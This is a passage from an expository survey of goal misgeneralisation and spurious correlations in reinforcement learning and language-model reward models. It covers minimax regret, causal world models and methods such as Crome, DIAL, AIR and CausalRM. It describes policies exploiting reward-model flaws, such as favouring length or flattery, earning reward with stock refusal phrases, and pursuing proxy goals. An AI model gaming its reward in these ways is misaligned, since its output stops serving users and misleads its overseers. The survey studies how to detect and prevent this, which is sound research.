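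Resetting the reference $n$ times multiplies the reward's effect by $n$, so it cannot correct a flaw that has no effect on the reward. Resets can also destroy the invariance of a well-chosen reference. Suppose the lamp is right 80% of the time in training. When lamp and sensor disagree, the lamp is right in 57% of cases, so the reward slightly favours following it. In those cases, the sensor-following reference gives the lamp's door a probability of 25%. Training with this reference held fixed raises that to 31%, while ten rounds with resets raise it to 85%, which turns the policy into a lamp follower. A fixed invariant reference is valuable because it limits how far training moves the policy toward whatever the training environments happen to reward.

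*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the original model a new role, correcting answers from the model in training. The original model repeats each answer with as few corrections as possible, and the model in training learns to produce the corrected version. In experiments on dialogue and programming, rewards kept rising with this method, levelled off with a fixed KL penalty, and eventually collapsed without any constraint. On four programming benchmarks, the method's average score was 30.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of DAPO, a strong recent training algorithm.

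The refiner guards against garbled or faulty answers, but it may leave a fluent answer that relies on a spurious feature unchanged, because the answer has no obvious fault. Ma and colleagues also discard corrections that do not increase the reward, which protects the model from bad edits as long as the reward is accurate. But if the reward favours long answers, a correction that removes padding lowers the reward and is discarded.

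## When several policies, or none, are optimal everywhere

We can choose a reference policy by requiring it to be optimal in every training environment only if exactly one policy qualifies. If several do, they have the same expected return in each training environment, so we can't use those returns to choose between them. If none does, we have to relax the requirement.

### The coin and the right-hand end

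In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward and ends the episode. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On these levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" produce the same behaviour, and both are optimal. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

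In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. In the coin game, every training level had a new layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more variety of this kind would not have prevented the problem.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The large effect at 2% is a little surprising. If going right picks up a randomly placed coin half the time by accident, a policy that ignores the coin loses half the reward in those levels but only 1% of the total reward available in training.

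Training also produced more than one wrong goal. The critic, the network that estimates future return, gave its highest estimates at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic rated highest. Reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right fit the training levels equally well as goals, and the critic came to rely on the wall while the policy network, trained on the same experience, relied on the direction.

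The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, agents learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a region around that corner, agents still used the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward doesn't determine whether that is a mistake, because every target in training was both yellow and a line.

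If two policies earn the same return in every training environment, they will still be tied however long training continues there. Which one the agent learns depends on the network and the learning algorithm. Only an environment where their returns differ can separate them, as the third environment did for the robot choosing between a lamp and a sensor.

### Keeping several hypotheses

An alternative is to learn several goals that fit the training data and choose between them later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. After ordinary training with the coin on the right, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved what it saw in the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two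 candidate reward functions, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin.

A person can then pick the right candidate by looking at one typical high-scoring image for each. This choice supplies one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions. The table shows how often each policy reached the coin in 50,000 test levels.

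| Policy | Coin reached |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent may have beaten random rightward moves by 3.6 points only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent with the chosen reward turned back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and some of its gain may come from extra practice on the new levels, which the standard agent did not have. A fairer comparison would give an agent the same practice with "go right" as its reward. The test was also run by a company on its own unpublished algorithm, using only one game.

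The method still needs a distinguishing environment, with levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, both to find the candidates and to show a person what they are choosing between. It does not need reward labels in those levels. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar method for classifiers, DivDis, which trains several output layers to disagree on unlabelled new data. Averaging the candidates works in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then go right, but it does not work for the robot with two doors, which can open only one.

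### When no policy is optimal everywhere

Now suppose the best attainable returns in two environments are 10 and 4, and no policy attains both. We must choose between two policies, P and Q.

| Policy | Returns | Lowest return | Regrets | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 and 2 | 2 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
| Q | 4 and 3 | 3 | 6 and 1 | 6 |

Neither is optimal in both environments. Maximising the lowest return selects Q, while minimising the highest regret selects P. The second rule is

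$$\min_\pi \max_{e} \Big(\max_{\pi'} J^e(\pi') - J^e(\pi)\Big)$$

Minimax regret is the closer relaxation of "optimal in every environment", because a policy is optimal everywhere exactly when its highest regret is zero. We can therefore raise the permitted regret from zero until some policy qualifies, which here happens at 2, with P. If a policy earned 10 and 4, minimax regret would select it and reject any policy that earned less in either environment. Maximising the lowest return would not reject a policy that earned 4 in both, because its lowest return would also be 4.

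The lowest return also depends on things that no policy can influence. Suppose every policy received 10 extra points in the second environment. P would then earn 10 and 12, and Q would earn 4 and 13, so the rule would switch from Q to P even though the difference between their returns in each environment would be the same as before. The regrets would not change. The results on effect-invariant policies measure gains over a baseline action for the same reason.

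Calculating regret requires knowing the best attainable return in each environment, which is often unknown. Regret also depends on the units of return. If the second environment's returns were multiplied by 10, the highest regrets would be 20 for P and 10 for Q, so Q would be preferred. Finally, regret doesn't measure the absolute level of return, which sometimes matters most. If any return below 2.5 means that the robot injures someone, Q is the better choice however large its regret in the first environment.

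### Training against the highest regret

Minimax regret also helps with ties that a few rare environments could break. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares it with maximising the average return. The paper calls each environment a level and scales returns between 0 and 1. A level distinguishes a proxy goal, such as "go right", from the true goal if some policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. Such levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment.

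Their first theorem concerns policies whose average training return is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than $\beta C$ short in deployment. For example, suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, and $C = 0.5$. A policy can then be within 0.01 of the best training average and still lose more than 0.5 in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and Langosco and colleagues' agents often avoided it when 2% of levels were varied.

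By the second theorem, a policy whose highest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any mix of levels. Because the policy observes the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, if necessary by treating each one separately. The minimum highest regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, which means its average regret over any mix is also at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every mix has a highest regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

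This guarantee covers only the levels included in the maximisation. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, where designers are perhaps most likely to have overlooked something. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that if no distinguishing level is available before deployment, other approaches may be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar situations.

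The guarantee is weaker if the policy cannot observe which level it is in. In the example with P and Q, suppose a third policy earns 8 and 2. Its highest regret is 2, the same as P's, so they tie under minimax regret, although P earns more in the first environment and the same in the second. If deployment consists only of the first environment, the third policy has an avoidable regret of 2. The theorem for this case adds a term to $\varepsilon$ for the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest regret attainable in deployment, which is 2 here. A refinement that keeps reducing regret in other environments once the highest regret is as low as possible would remove this avoidable regret.

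### How the adversary picks levels

In practice, a program called the adversary searches for levels with high regret while the policy trains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions, PLR and ACCEL. Both keep a store of 4,096 levels and alternate between the first two steps below. ACCEL adds the third step.

1. Draw new levels from the ordinary training distribution, estimate the current policy's regret in each, and keep those with the highest regret.
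2. Train the policy on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.
3. Make 12 random changes to the levels just used, such as adding a wall, and keep the altered versions that have high regret.

The comparison method, domain randomisation, draws every training level from a fixed distribution. The three tasks were mazes modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as extra comparisons. Almost all test levels were distinguishing. The last column shows roughly what share domain randomisation needed to learn the intended goal.

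| Task | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In the first task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with a smaller share. In most cases, the adversary selected these levels far more often than they occurred in the training distribution. ACCEL with exact regret values was the most robust, doing well on all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Training with an adversary took about twice as long as domain randomisation because estimating regret requires extra runs of the policy.

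The standard version of ACCEL also failed at a share of zero. Its changes never moved the cheese out of the corner, so it could produce more distinguishing levels only after it had found one. A version that could move the cheese succeeded even at zero. The adversary can therefore find distinguishing levels that the designer has not identified, if the set it searches contains them.

Exact regret values are rarely available. For these mazes, a path-finding algorithm computed the best possible return. The practical estimate instead uses the highest return achieved so far in training on that level, which fails when the agent is unlikely to reach a good result by chance. If an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one, and now opens one, its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is about 2. The adversary then discards a level that the agent needs. This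 probably happened in the keys-and-chests task, where ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the lowest return. In some levels, random walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy earns 0. An adversary that selects levels with low returns therefore favours these impossible levels. The agent learns nothing from them, and the resulting policies did not perform capably in any level. A regret-based adversary quickly drops impossible levels because their regret is zero.

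### Low regret and causal models

Finding a policy with low regret everywhere may also require a lot of knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

They describe the environment by a causal graph over variables with finitely many values, some of which may be hidden from the agent. The agent makes one decision, and its reward depends on the decision and on some of the variables. A shift sets a variable to a fixed value or changes its value by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as adding 1. The set of shifts includes all random mixtures of such changes. There are two further assumptions:

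- The decision does not influence the variables that affect the reward.
- The best policy is not the same for every distribution of the variables.

For almost all tasks of this kind, the optimal policies under all the shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the reward, directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average.

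The proof looks for the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a technician has to decide whether to replace a pump without being able to inspect it. Replacing it earns 1 if the pump is failing and loses 1 if it is sound, while leaving it alone earns 0. Somebody keeps the water pressure high, which makes 20% of pumps fail, so replacing a pump earns −0.6 on average. Now somebody also breaks a share $m$ of the pumps deliberately. Replacing a pump then earns

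$$m - 0.6(1-m) = 1.6m - 0.6$$

so an optimal technician who knows about both changes starts replacing pumps when $m$ reaches 37.5%. An observer who knows the rewards and sees this threshold can work backwards to the failure rate of 20%. If the threshold under normal pressure is 47%, the failure rate there is about 5%, so pressure must be a cause of failure. If pressure merely went along with failure, setting it to a different level would not have moved the threshold.

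If the technician is only nearly optimal, the observer learns less. With a permitted regret of 0.08, the technician could switch anywhere between 32.5% and 42.5%, which corresponds to a failure rate between 13% and 26%. Richens and Everitt prove that for small regrets, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and that weak causal links can become undetectable. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

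The result concerns what someone could reconstruct from the agent's decisions. It does not imply that a network stores a graph in a recognisable form, or that training will produce a suitable model. If the training data fit several causal structures, no method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts. For example, data from a single environment are often not enough to tell whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

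The first assumption excludes most reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to such tasks, including sequences of decisions with incomplete observations.

### Fixed policies and policies that are told of the shift

Richens and Everitt's agent is told which shift has occurred and can use a different decision rule for each shift. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward knowing that its patients have received a treatment. An invariant policy instead applies the same rule to its features in every environment.

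The theorem also covers policies that aren't told which environment they are in, since a policy that has low regret without this information could receive it and ignore it. But there may be no policy that has low regret without it. Suppose all the pumps are broken in one environment and all are sound in another. A technician who knows which environment they are in has zero regret. One who doesn't know, and can't inspect the pumps, can do no better than replace them half the time, which gives a regret of 0.5 in both environments.

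A fixed policy can succeed if its observations reveal what it needs to know. In CoinRun the image shows where the coin is, so the single rule "reach the coin" works wherever the coin lies. The maze experiments are similar, because the agent sees the whole maze.

The theorem assumes that an agent is robust to shifts in all the variables of its environment, including those that change the best decision. Invariance to a nuisance factor is a much weaker condition. A robot that copes with keys of every colour may simply ignore colour, so its success does not show that it knows what causes what. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still reveals some causal knowledge, but less.

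An agent that has to work out which shift has occurred falls between the two cases. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes planning with a joint belief about the current state and the environment. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only part of the state. If the technician thinks that a pump is failing with probability $p$, replacing it is worth $2p-1$ and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the value of the best decision is the higher of two straight lines. The paper proves that over any finite number of steps, the value is still the maximum of several linear functions of the belief, even when the shift is unknown. Planning methods for ordinary POMDPs rely on the same property. The agent can then adapt as it gets evidence about the shift, but it must start with a causal model of the environment.

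## Language models trained on preferences

A language model is also a policy. It observes a prompt and the text written so far, and its action is the next piece of text. For most requests nobody can write down a reward, so developers estimate one from people's choices between answers. Like any predictor, this estimate can rely on spurious correlations, and training then pushes the policy to exploit them.

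### From comparisons to a policy

The usual procedure has three stages, as Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers.
2. Have this model write two answers to each prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train a reward model on their choices.
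3. Use reinforcement learning, typically PPO, to raise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty towards the model from the first stage.

The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If they did prefer $y_w$, the training loss is

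$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A score difference of 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the loss, so raising every score for one prompt by the same amount doesn't change the loss.

### Environments in preference data

For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two answers and the target is the person's choice. An environment could be a subject area, a group of annotators, a way of wording requests, or a range of lengths or styles. Length can also be the nuisance factor. For example, longer answers may win more often on legal questions than on arithmetic. Comparing the two subject areas would then show that the relationship between length and preference is unstable.

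Annotator groups are the hardest case. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) assumes that the relation between an answer's real qualities and its reward would stay the same with a different labeller. But people can disagree about what makes an answer good. Suppose one group prefers the more formal of two otherwise equal answers 80% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. A reward model that ignores formality is stable across the groups but matches neither group's preference. Invariance cannot fix this, because the groups differ in how the cause relates to the target. None of the methods below uses annotator groups as environments.

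### How a reward model comes to favour length or flattery

Suppose a reward model can detect accuracy only roughly, so that the answer with more signs of accuracy wins 75% of comparisons, while the longer answer wins 80%. If the two cues' errors are independent, the best weights are $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for the signs of accuracy and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for length. The reward model therefore favours the longer answer when the cues conflict, just as ERM favours colour over the digit in Coloured MNIST.

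Training a policy on this reward amplifies the preference. When a long and a short answer show equal signs of accuracy, the KL-penalised optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the long one by 16. If both answers were equally likely under the reference policy, the trained policy chooses the long one 94% of the time.

Moya and colleagues describe two ways a spurious feature can gain weight. Winning answers may have more of it on average, or it may correlate with real differences in quality and so share some of their predictive value. Both are properties of the distribution the comparisons are drawn from, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove them.

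Flattery can enter in the same way if annotators tend to choose answers that agree with them. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added an eager opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. In pairs where only one answer had the phrase, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. A standard reward model trained on these pairs was 59.2% accurate on test pairs where the phrase appeared at random in 30% of answers, compared with 70.6% for the same kind of model trained and tested on unaltered data. The phrase is a crude stand-in for flattery, since it doesn't endorse anybody's opinion, but the experiment shows how readily a reward model picks up a cue unrelated to quality.

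### Group-invariant policy training

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues applied invariance to the policy itself. They had no environment labels, so they added a small classifier to PPO's critic that assigns each conversation to one of two groups, with some probability for each. The classifier learns to make the groups' average returns as different as possible, while the policy maximises

$$J(\pi) - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(J_1(\pi), J_2(\pi)\big)$$

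where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average returns in the two groups. This is V-REx with returns in place of risks and inferred groups in place of known environments. In practice, the classifier separated conversations where the reward rose quickly from those where it rose slowly.

The strength of the KL penalty also depends on the group. Zheng and colleagues multiply its usual weight $\eta$ by the probability that an answer belongs to the better-performing group. An answer with a 90% probability gets a penalty 4.5 times as strong as one with a 20% probability. The idea is that the policy is more likely to exploit the reward model's errors on easy prompts, and needs more freedom to find good answers to hard ones. Since probabilities are at most 1, this also weakens the overall penalty for a given $\eta$.

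They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained by PPO with a fixed KL penalty. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Version | Harmful requests | Ordinary requests | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
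| Without the varying KL penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| Without the group-variance penalty | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |

Human judges gave similar results for the full method. Against DPO, it won and lost about equally often on harmful requests, but won more often than it lost on the other two tasks.

Zheng and colleagues call this group-invariant learning. Requiring equal returns has the same drawback as requiring equal risks, because a policy that is optimal in both groups still violates the constraint if one group is harder. Lin and colleagues' impossibility result also applies, since groups inferred from returns may not differ in any spurious correlation. The improvement may come mainly from giving more weight to hard prompts, as group DRO does.

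### Reward models for a new domain

Preference data are easier to collect in English than in many other languages, and for short texts than for long ones. DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), combines labelled comparisons from the easier domain (the source) with unlabelled prompts and answers from the harder one (the target). It is one of the methods that make feature distributions equal across domains.

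A language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as the representation. A reward head learns from the source comparisons. A second head, the critic $d$, learns to separate the two domains by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d(x,y)]$$

subject to a penalty that keeps $d$ from changing too steeply. The maximum approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the source embeddings to turn them into the target embeddings. The language model learns to reduce this distance while keeping the reward head accurate on the source.

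The justification is a bound on the error in the target domain,

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \le \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the domains and $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change. But a small distance between embeddings does not guarantee that good answers in one domain line up with good answers in the other. Wu and Choudhury give an example themselves. In the source task, the model has to pick the one vegetable among several fruits, and in the target task the one fruit among several vegetables. It could align the two sets of embeddings and still learn the rule "not a fruit", which is right in the first task and wrong in the second. They suggest more varied target data as a remedy.

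DIAL was tested on four kinds of transfer with Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. The first three rows show average accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the rank correlation with human essay scores.

| Transfer | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| Formal text to noisy internet text | 67 | 70 | 73 |
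| 10 labelled safety examples to the full data set | 84 | 92 | 100 |
| Fragments of essays to whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the language test, DIAL did as well as a reward model trained on labels in the target language. On essays, it did far worse than a reward model trained on target labels, and a simpler baseline that also trained the model to reproduce the preferred source answers matched its rank correlation of 0.56. Another baseline, further training on unlabelled target text, did not improve on source labels alone in the first three tests.

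In a separate test of a spurious rule, the model had to find the odd one out among five foods, and the training data always used the same main category. The source-only reward model often did no better than random guessing on other categories, while DIAL generalised to them.

DIAL requires data from the target domain, so it is not a zero-shot method. Matching the embeddings works best if good answers are equally common in both domains. In the source comparisons, exactly half of the answers are preferred ones. If nearly all the target answers are good, matching the two distributions could push the embeddings of some good answers towards those of rejected source answers.

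### Answers altered in relevant or irrelevant ways

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, changes the training data instead of the objective used to train the representation. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and that all other attributes of the answer, including length and formatting, are spurious.

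Crome first asks a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) to list the causal attributes that matter for a question. It then creates two kinds of additional pairs:

- **Causal pairs:** the language model rewrites an answer so that one causal attribute gets better or worse and the rest changes as little as possible. The label favours the better version.
- **Neutral pairs:** two existing answers appear with an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie.

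For example, a long, clear explanation of photosynthesis and a short, confused one are equally useless to somebody who asked about train times. If the reward model scores the long one higher, it is responding to something other than relevance to the question. The neutral pairs include the rewritten answers, so they also cover features that tend to change with a causal attribute, such as length, which tends to change when an answer becomes clearer.

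With $\Delta$ for the difference between two scores, the loss is

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The second sum is lowest when tied answers have equal scores. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the experiments, a tied pair contributes 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2. Before training, Crome discards the additional pairs that an ordinary reward model already judges correctly and confidently.

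Even when trained on the neutral pairs, a flexible reward model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic and still reward it when they are relevant, much as a robot can learn separate routines for red and green keys. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs. They compared Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question. Each cell gives average accuracy in per cent for the ordinary model, RRM and Crome, in that order.

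| Base model | Model that compares two answers | Model that scores one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 / 82.5 / 87.8 | 79.1 / 83.5 / 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.2 / 82.0 / 83.2 | 72.7 / 78.2 / 80.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.8 / 66.2 / 70.7 | 65.5 / 67.0 / 72.5 |

Crome had the highest average in all six comparisons. It scored 6.5 to 12.4 points higher than RRM on safety questions, but up to 2.2 points lower on ordinary chat in five of the six.

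RewardBench does not isolate spurious features, so a second benchmark, reWordBench, alters the inputs without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. With the largest base model, Crome was ahead on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. Its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Because these drops are similar, much of Crome's lead on altered inputs comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

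The neutral pairs help, since every version with them beat a version with causal pairs alone. Replacing Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the helper model lowered Crome's RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2%, which is still above RRM's.

### Holding open-ended prompts to a verifiable standard

A model that answers a request correctly in one form may fail on the same request in another. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats each form as an environment. Some forms, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check. Open-ended forms need a judge, usually another language model, whose scores are noisier and easier to exploit.

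An obvious approach is to add the V-REx penalty on the variance of the risks. Wang and colleagues show why this can backfire. With two forms, the gradient of the penalty is proportional to

$$(R_1 - R_2)(\nabla R_1 - \nabla R_2)$$

If the checkable form has the lower risk $R_1$, gradient descent on the variance penalty lowers $R_2$ but also raises $R_1$. Suppose $R_1$ is 0.1 and $R_2$ is 0.5, and $R_2$ is hard to reduce. A small increase in $R_1$ raises the average risk by 0.5 times that increase and lowers the variance by about 0.2 times that increase. With a penalty weight above 2.5, making the model slightly worse on the checkable form therefore lowers the objective.

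Their alternative, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), treats the checkable form as a fixed anchor. The penalty is

$$\sum_{c \ne \text{anchor}} \big(R_c - \mathrm{sg}[R_{\text{anchor}}]\big)^2$$

where sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats the anchor's risk as a constant. The penalty can then shrink only through changes in the open-ended risks. If open-ended answers earn less than the anchor, it strengthens the learning signal from their rewards. If they earn more, it counts this as a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge and pushes their reward down. The anchor is not completely protected, because both forms share one network and a change made for one can affect the other. The penalty also compares a program's score with a judge's score, which makes sense only if the two scales are comparable.

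Wang and colleagues added AIR to GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on a mixture of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics tasks, each with anchor and open-ended versions. All methods used the same groups of prompts. The table gives group accuracy, the percentage of tasks for which the model got every version right. The new prompts came from different models and procedures.

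| Prompts | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.2 | 35.4 | 84.6 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.3 | 7.2 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| Safety, new | 13.7 | 8.8 | 60.8 |
| Moral reasoning, new | 14.7 | 3.7 | 47.8 |
| Mathematics, new | 40.7 | 42.5 | 61.1 |

AIR raised group accuracy by an average of 12.7 percentage points on familiar prompts and 33.5 on new ones. With another algorithm, GSPO, the gains were similar for safety and moral reasoning, but accuracy on new mathematics prompts fell from 54.9% to 51.3%. V-REx hurt performance most on safety and moral reasoning, where the gap in reliability between checkable and open-ended prompts is largest. This fits Wang and colleagues' explanation, but the averages combine both kinds of prompt, so they aren't direct evidence that performance on the anchors fell.

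Group accuracy is demanding because it counts a task as correct only if the model gets every version right. GPT-5.2, which was not trained on these task groups, answered 85.1% of individual new safety prompts correctly but got every version right in 26.5% of tasks. Independent errors alone could explain this gap, since a model with 85.1% accuracy would get eight unrelated prompts all right 27% of the time. AIR also raised accuracy on individual new safety prompts from 73.0% to 88.2%, so its benefit does not come only from concentrating errors in the same tasks.

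In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge used in training with a rule that gave full reward for stock refusal phrases. Ordinary GRPO earned almost the maximum reward but did badly under a strict evaluation. The policy trained with AIR also learned to earn the reward but did much better in the evaluation. The penalty cannot fully explain this improvement, because it is zero once both kinds of prompt earn the same average reward, even if the open-ended answers are empty apologies. Training on anchors presumably shaped what the network learned before the average rewards became equal.

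### Knowing which attributes are irrelevant

Many corrections for spurious preferences begin with a list of irrelevant attributes. For example, a developer who knows that a reward model favours length can penalise length. But the list may be incomplete, and even a familiar attribute can bias scores in an unexpected direction. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the standard reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, so a length penalty would have strengthened the bias. The solutions compared were for different problems, however, so differences between the problems may explain part of the pattern. Length can also be relevant, such as when a user asks for a short summary.

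Selective tie learning, Moya and colleagues' method of adding pairs of equally good answers, depends heavily on knowing the irrelevant attributes, because it makes each pair by altering only those attributes in a preferred answer. The effect of training on such a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the difference in reward that the current policy implies between the two answers. A tie has no effect when $m$ is zero, so one version of the method trains only on the ties with the largest differences. Moya and colleagues tested this version with Llama-3.2-1B on data where the spurious correlations reversed after training. With 500 selected ties, the model reached 92.1% accuracy on a hotel-recommendation task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On a task where the number of emojis was the spurious feature, the accuracies were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers had created the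 spurious correlations in both tasks themselves, so they knew exactly what to alter.

Crome needs a list of relevant attributes, though not of irrelevant ones. If the helper model lists "thoroughness" and makes answers more thorough by padding them, the reward model learns from the causal pairs to favour length. AIR needs groups of prompts that call for the same behaviour. Choosing these groups also requires a judgement about relevance, because a change in wording can change what the user is asking for.

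Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, needs neither list. It splits the embedding into two parts and predicts the reward from the first alone. An information bottleneck limits what the first part can contain, and an adversary helps to remove from the second part anything that predicts people's choices. It must also be possible to reconstruct the original embedding from the two parts together. But if length predicts people's choices in the training data, this objective moves information about length into the first part. With a single pooled data set, nothing in the objective distinguishes predictors that are stable across environments from those that aren't.

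In the test with the planted phrase, CausalRM's accuracy nevertheless fell by only 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for the standard reward model. The bottleneck may have helped, since InfoRM, which has a bottleneck but no second part, lost only 4.0 points. The result is encouraging for one artificial cue, but it gives no general reason to expect the split to separate causes from shortcuts.

### Whether a better reward model gives a better policy

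Reward-model accuracy is convenient to measure, but the policy's performance matters more. Yang and colleagues measured both in mathematics, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and PPO. GoalRM, another baseline, learns representations that help to tell good answers from bad ones. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of each reward model and then of the policy trained on it. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's accuracy was 66.9% on familiar problem sets and 80.0% on new ones.

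| Reward model | Familiar problem sets | New problem sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9 / 67.8 | 83.0 / 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 / 72.5 | 82.2 / 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 / 48.0 | 82.5 / 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 / 74.0 | 85.6 / 89.6 |

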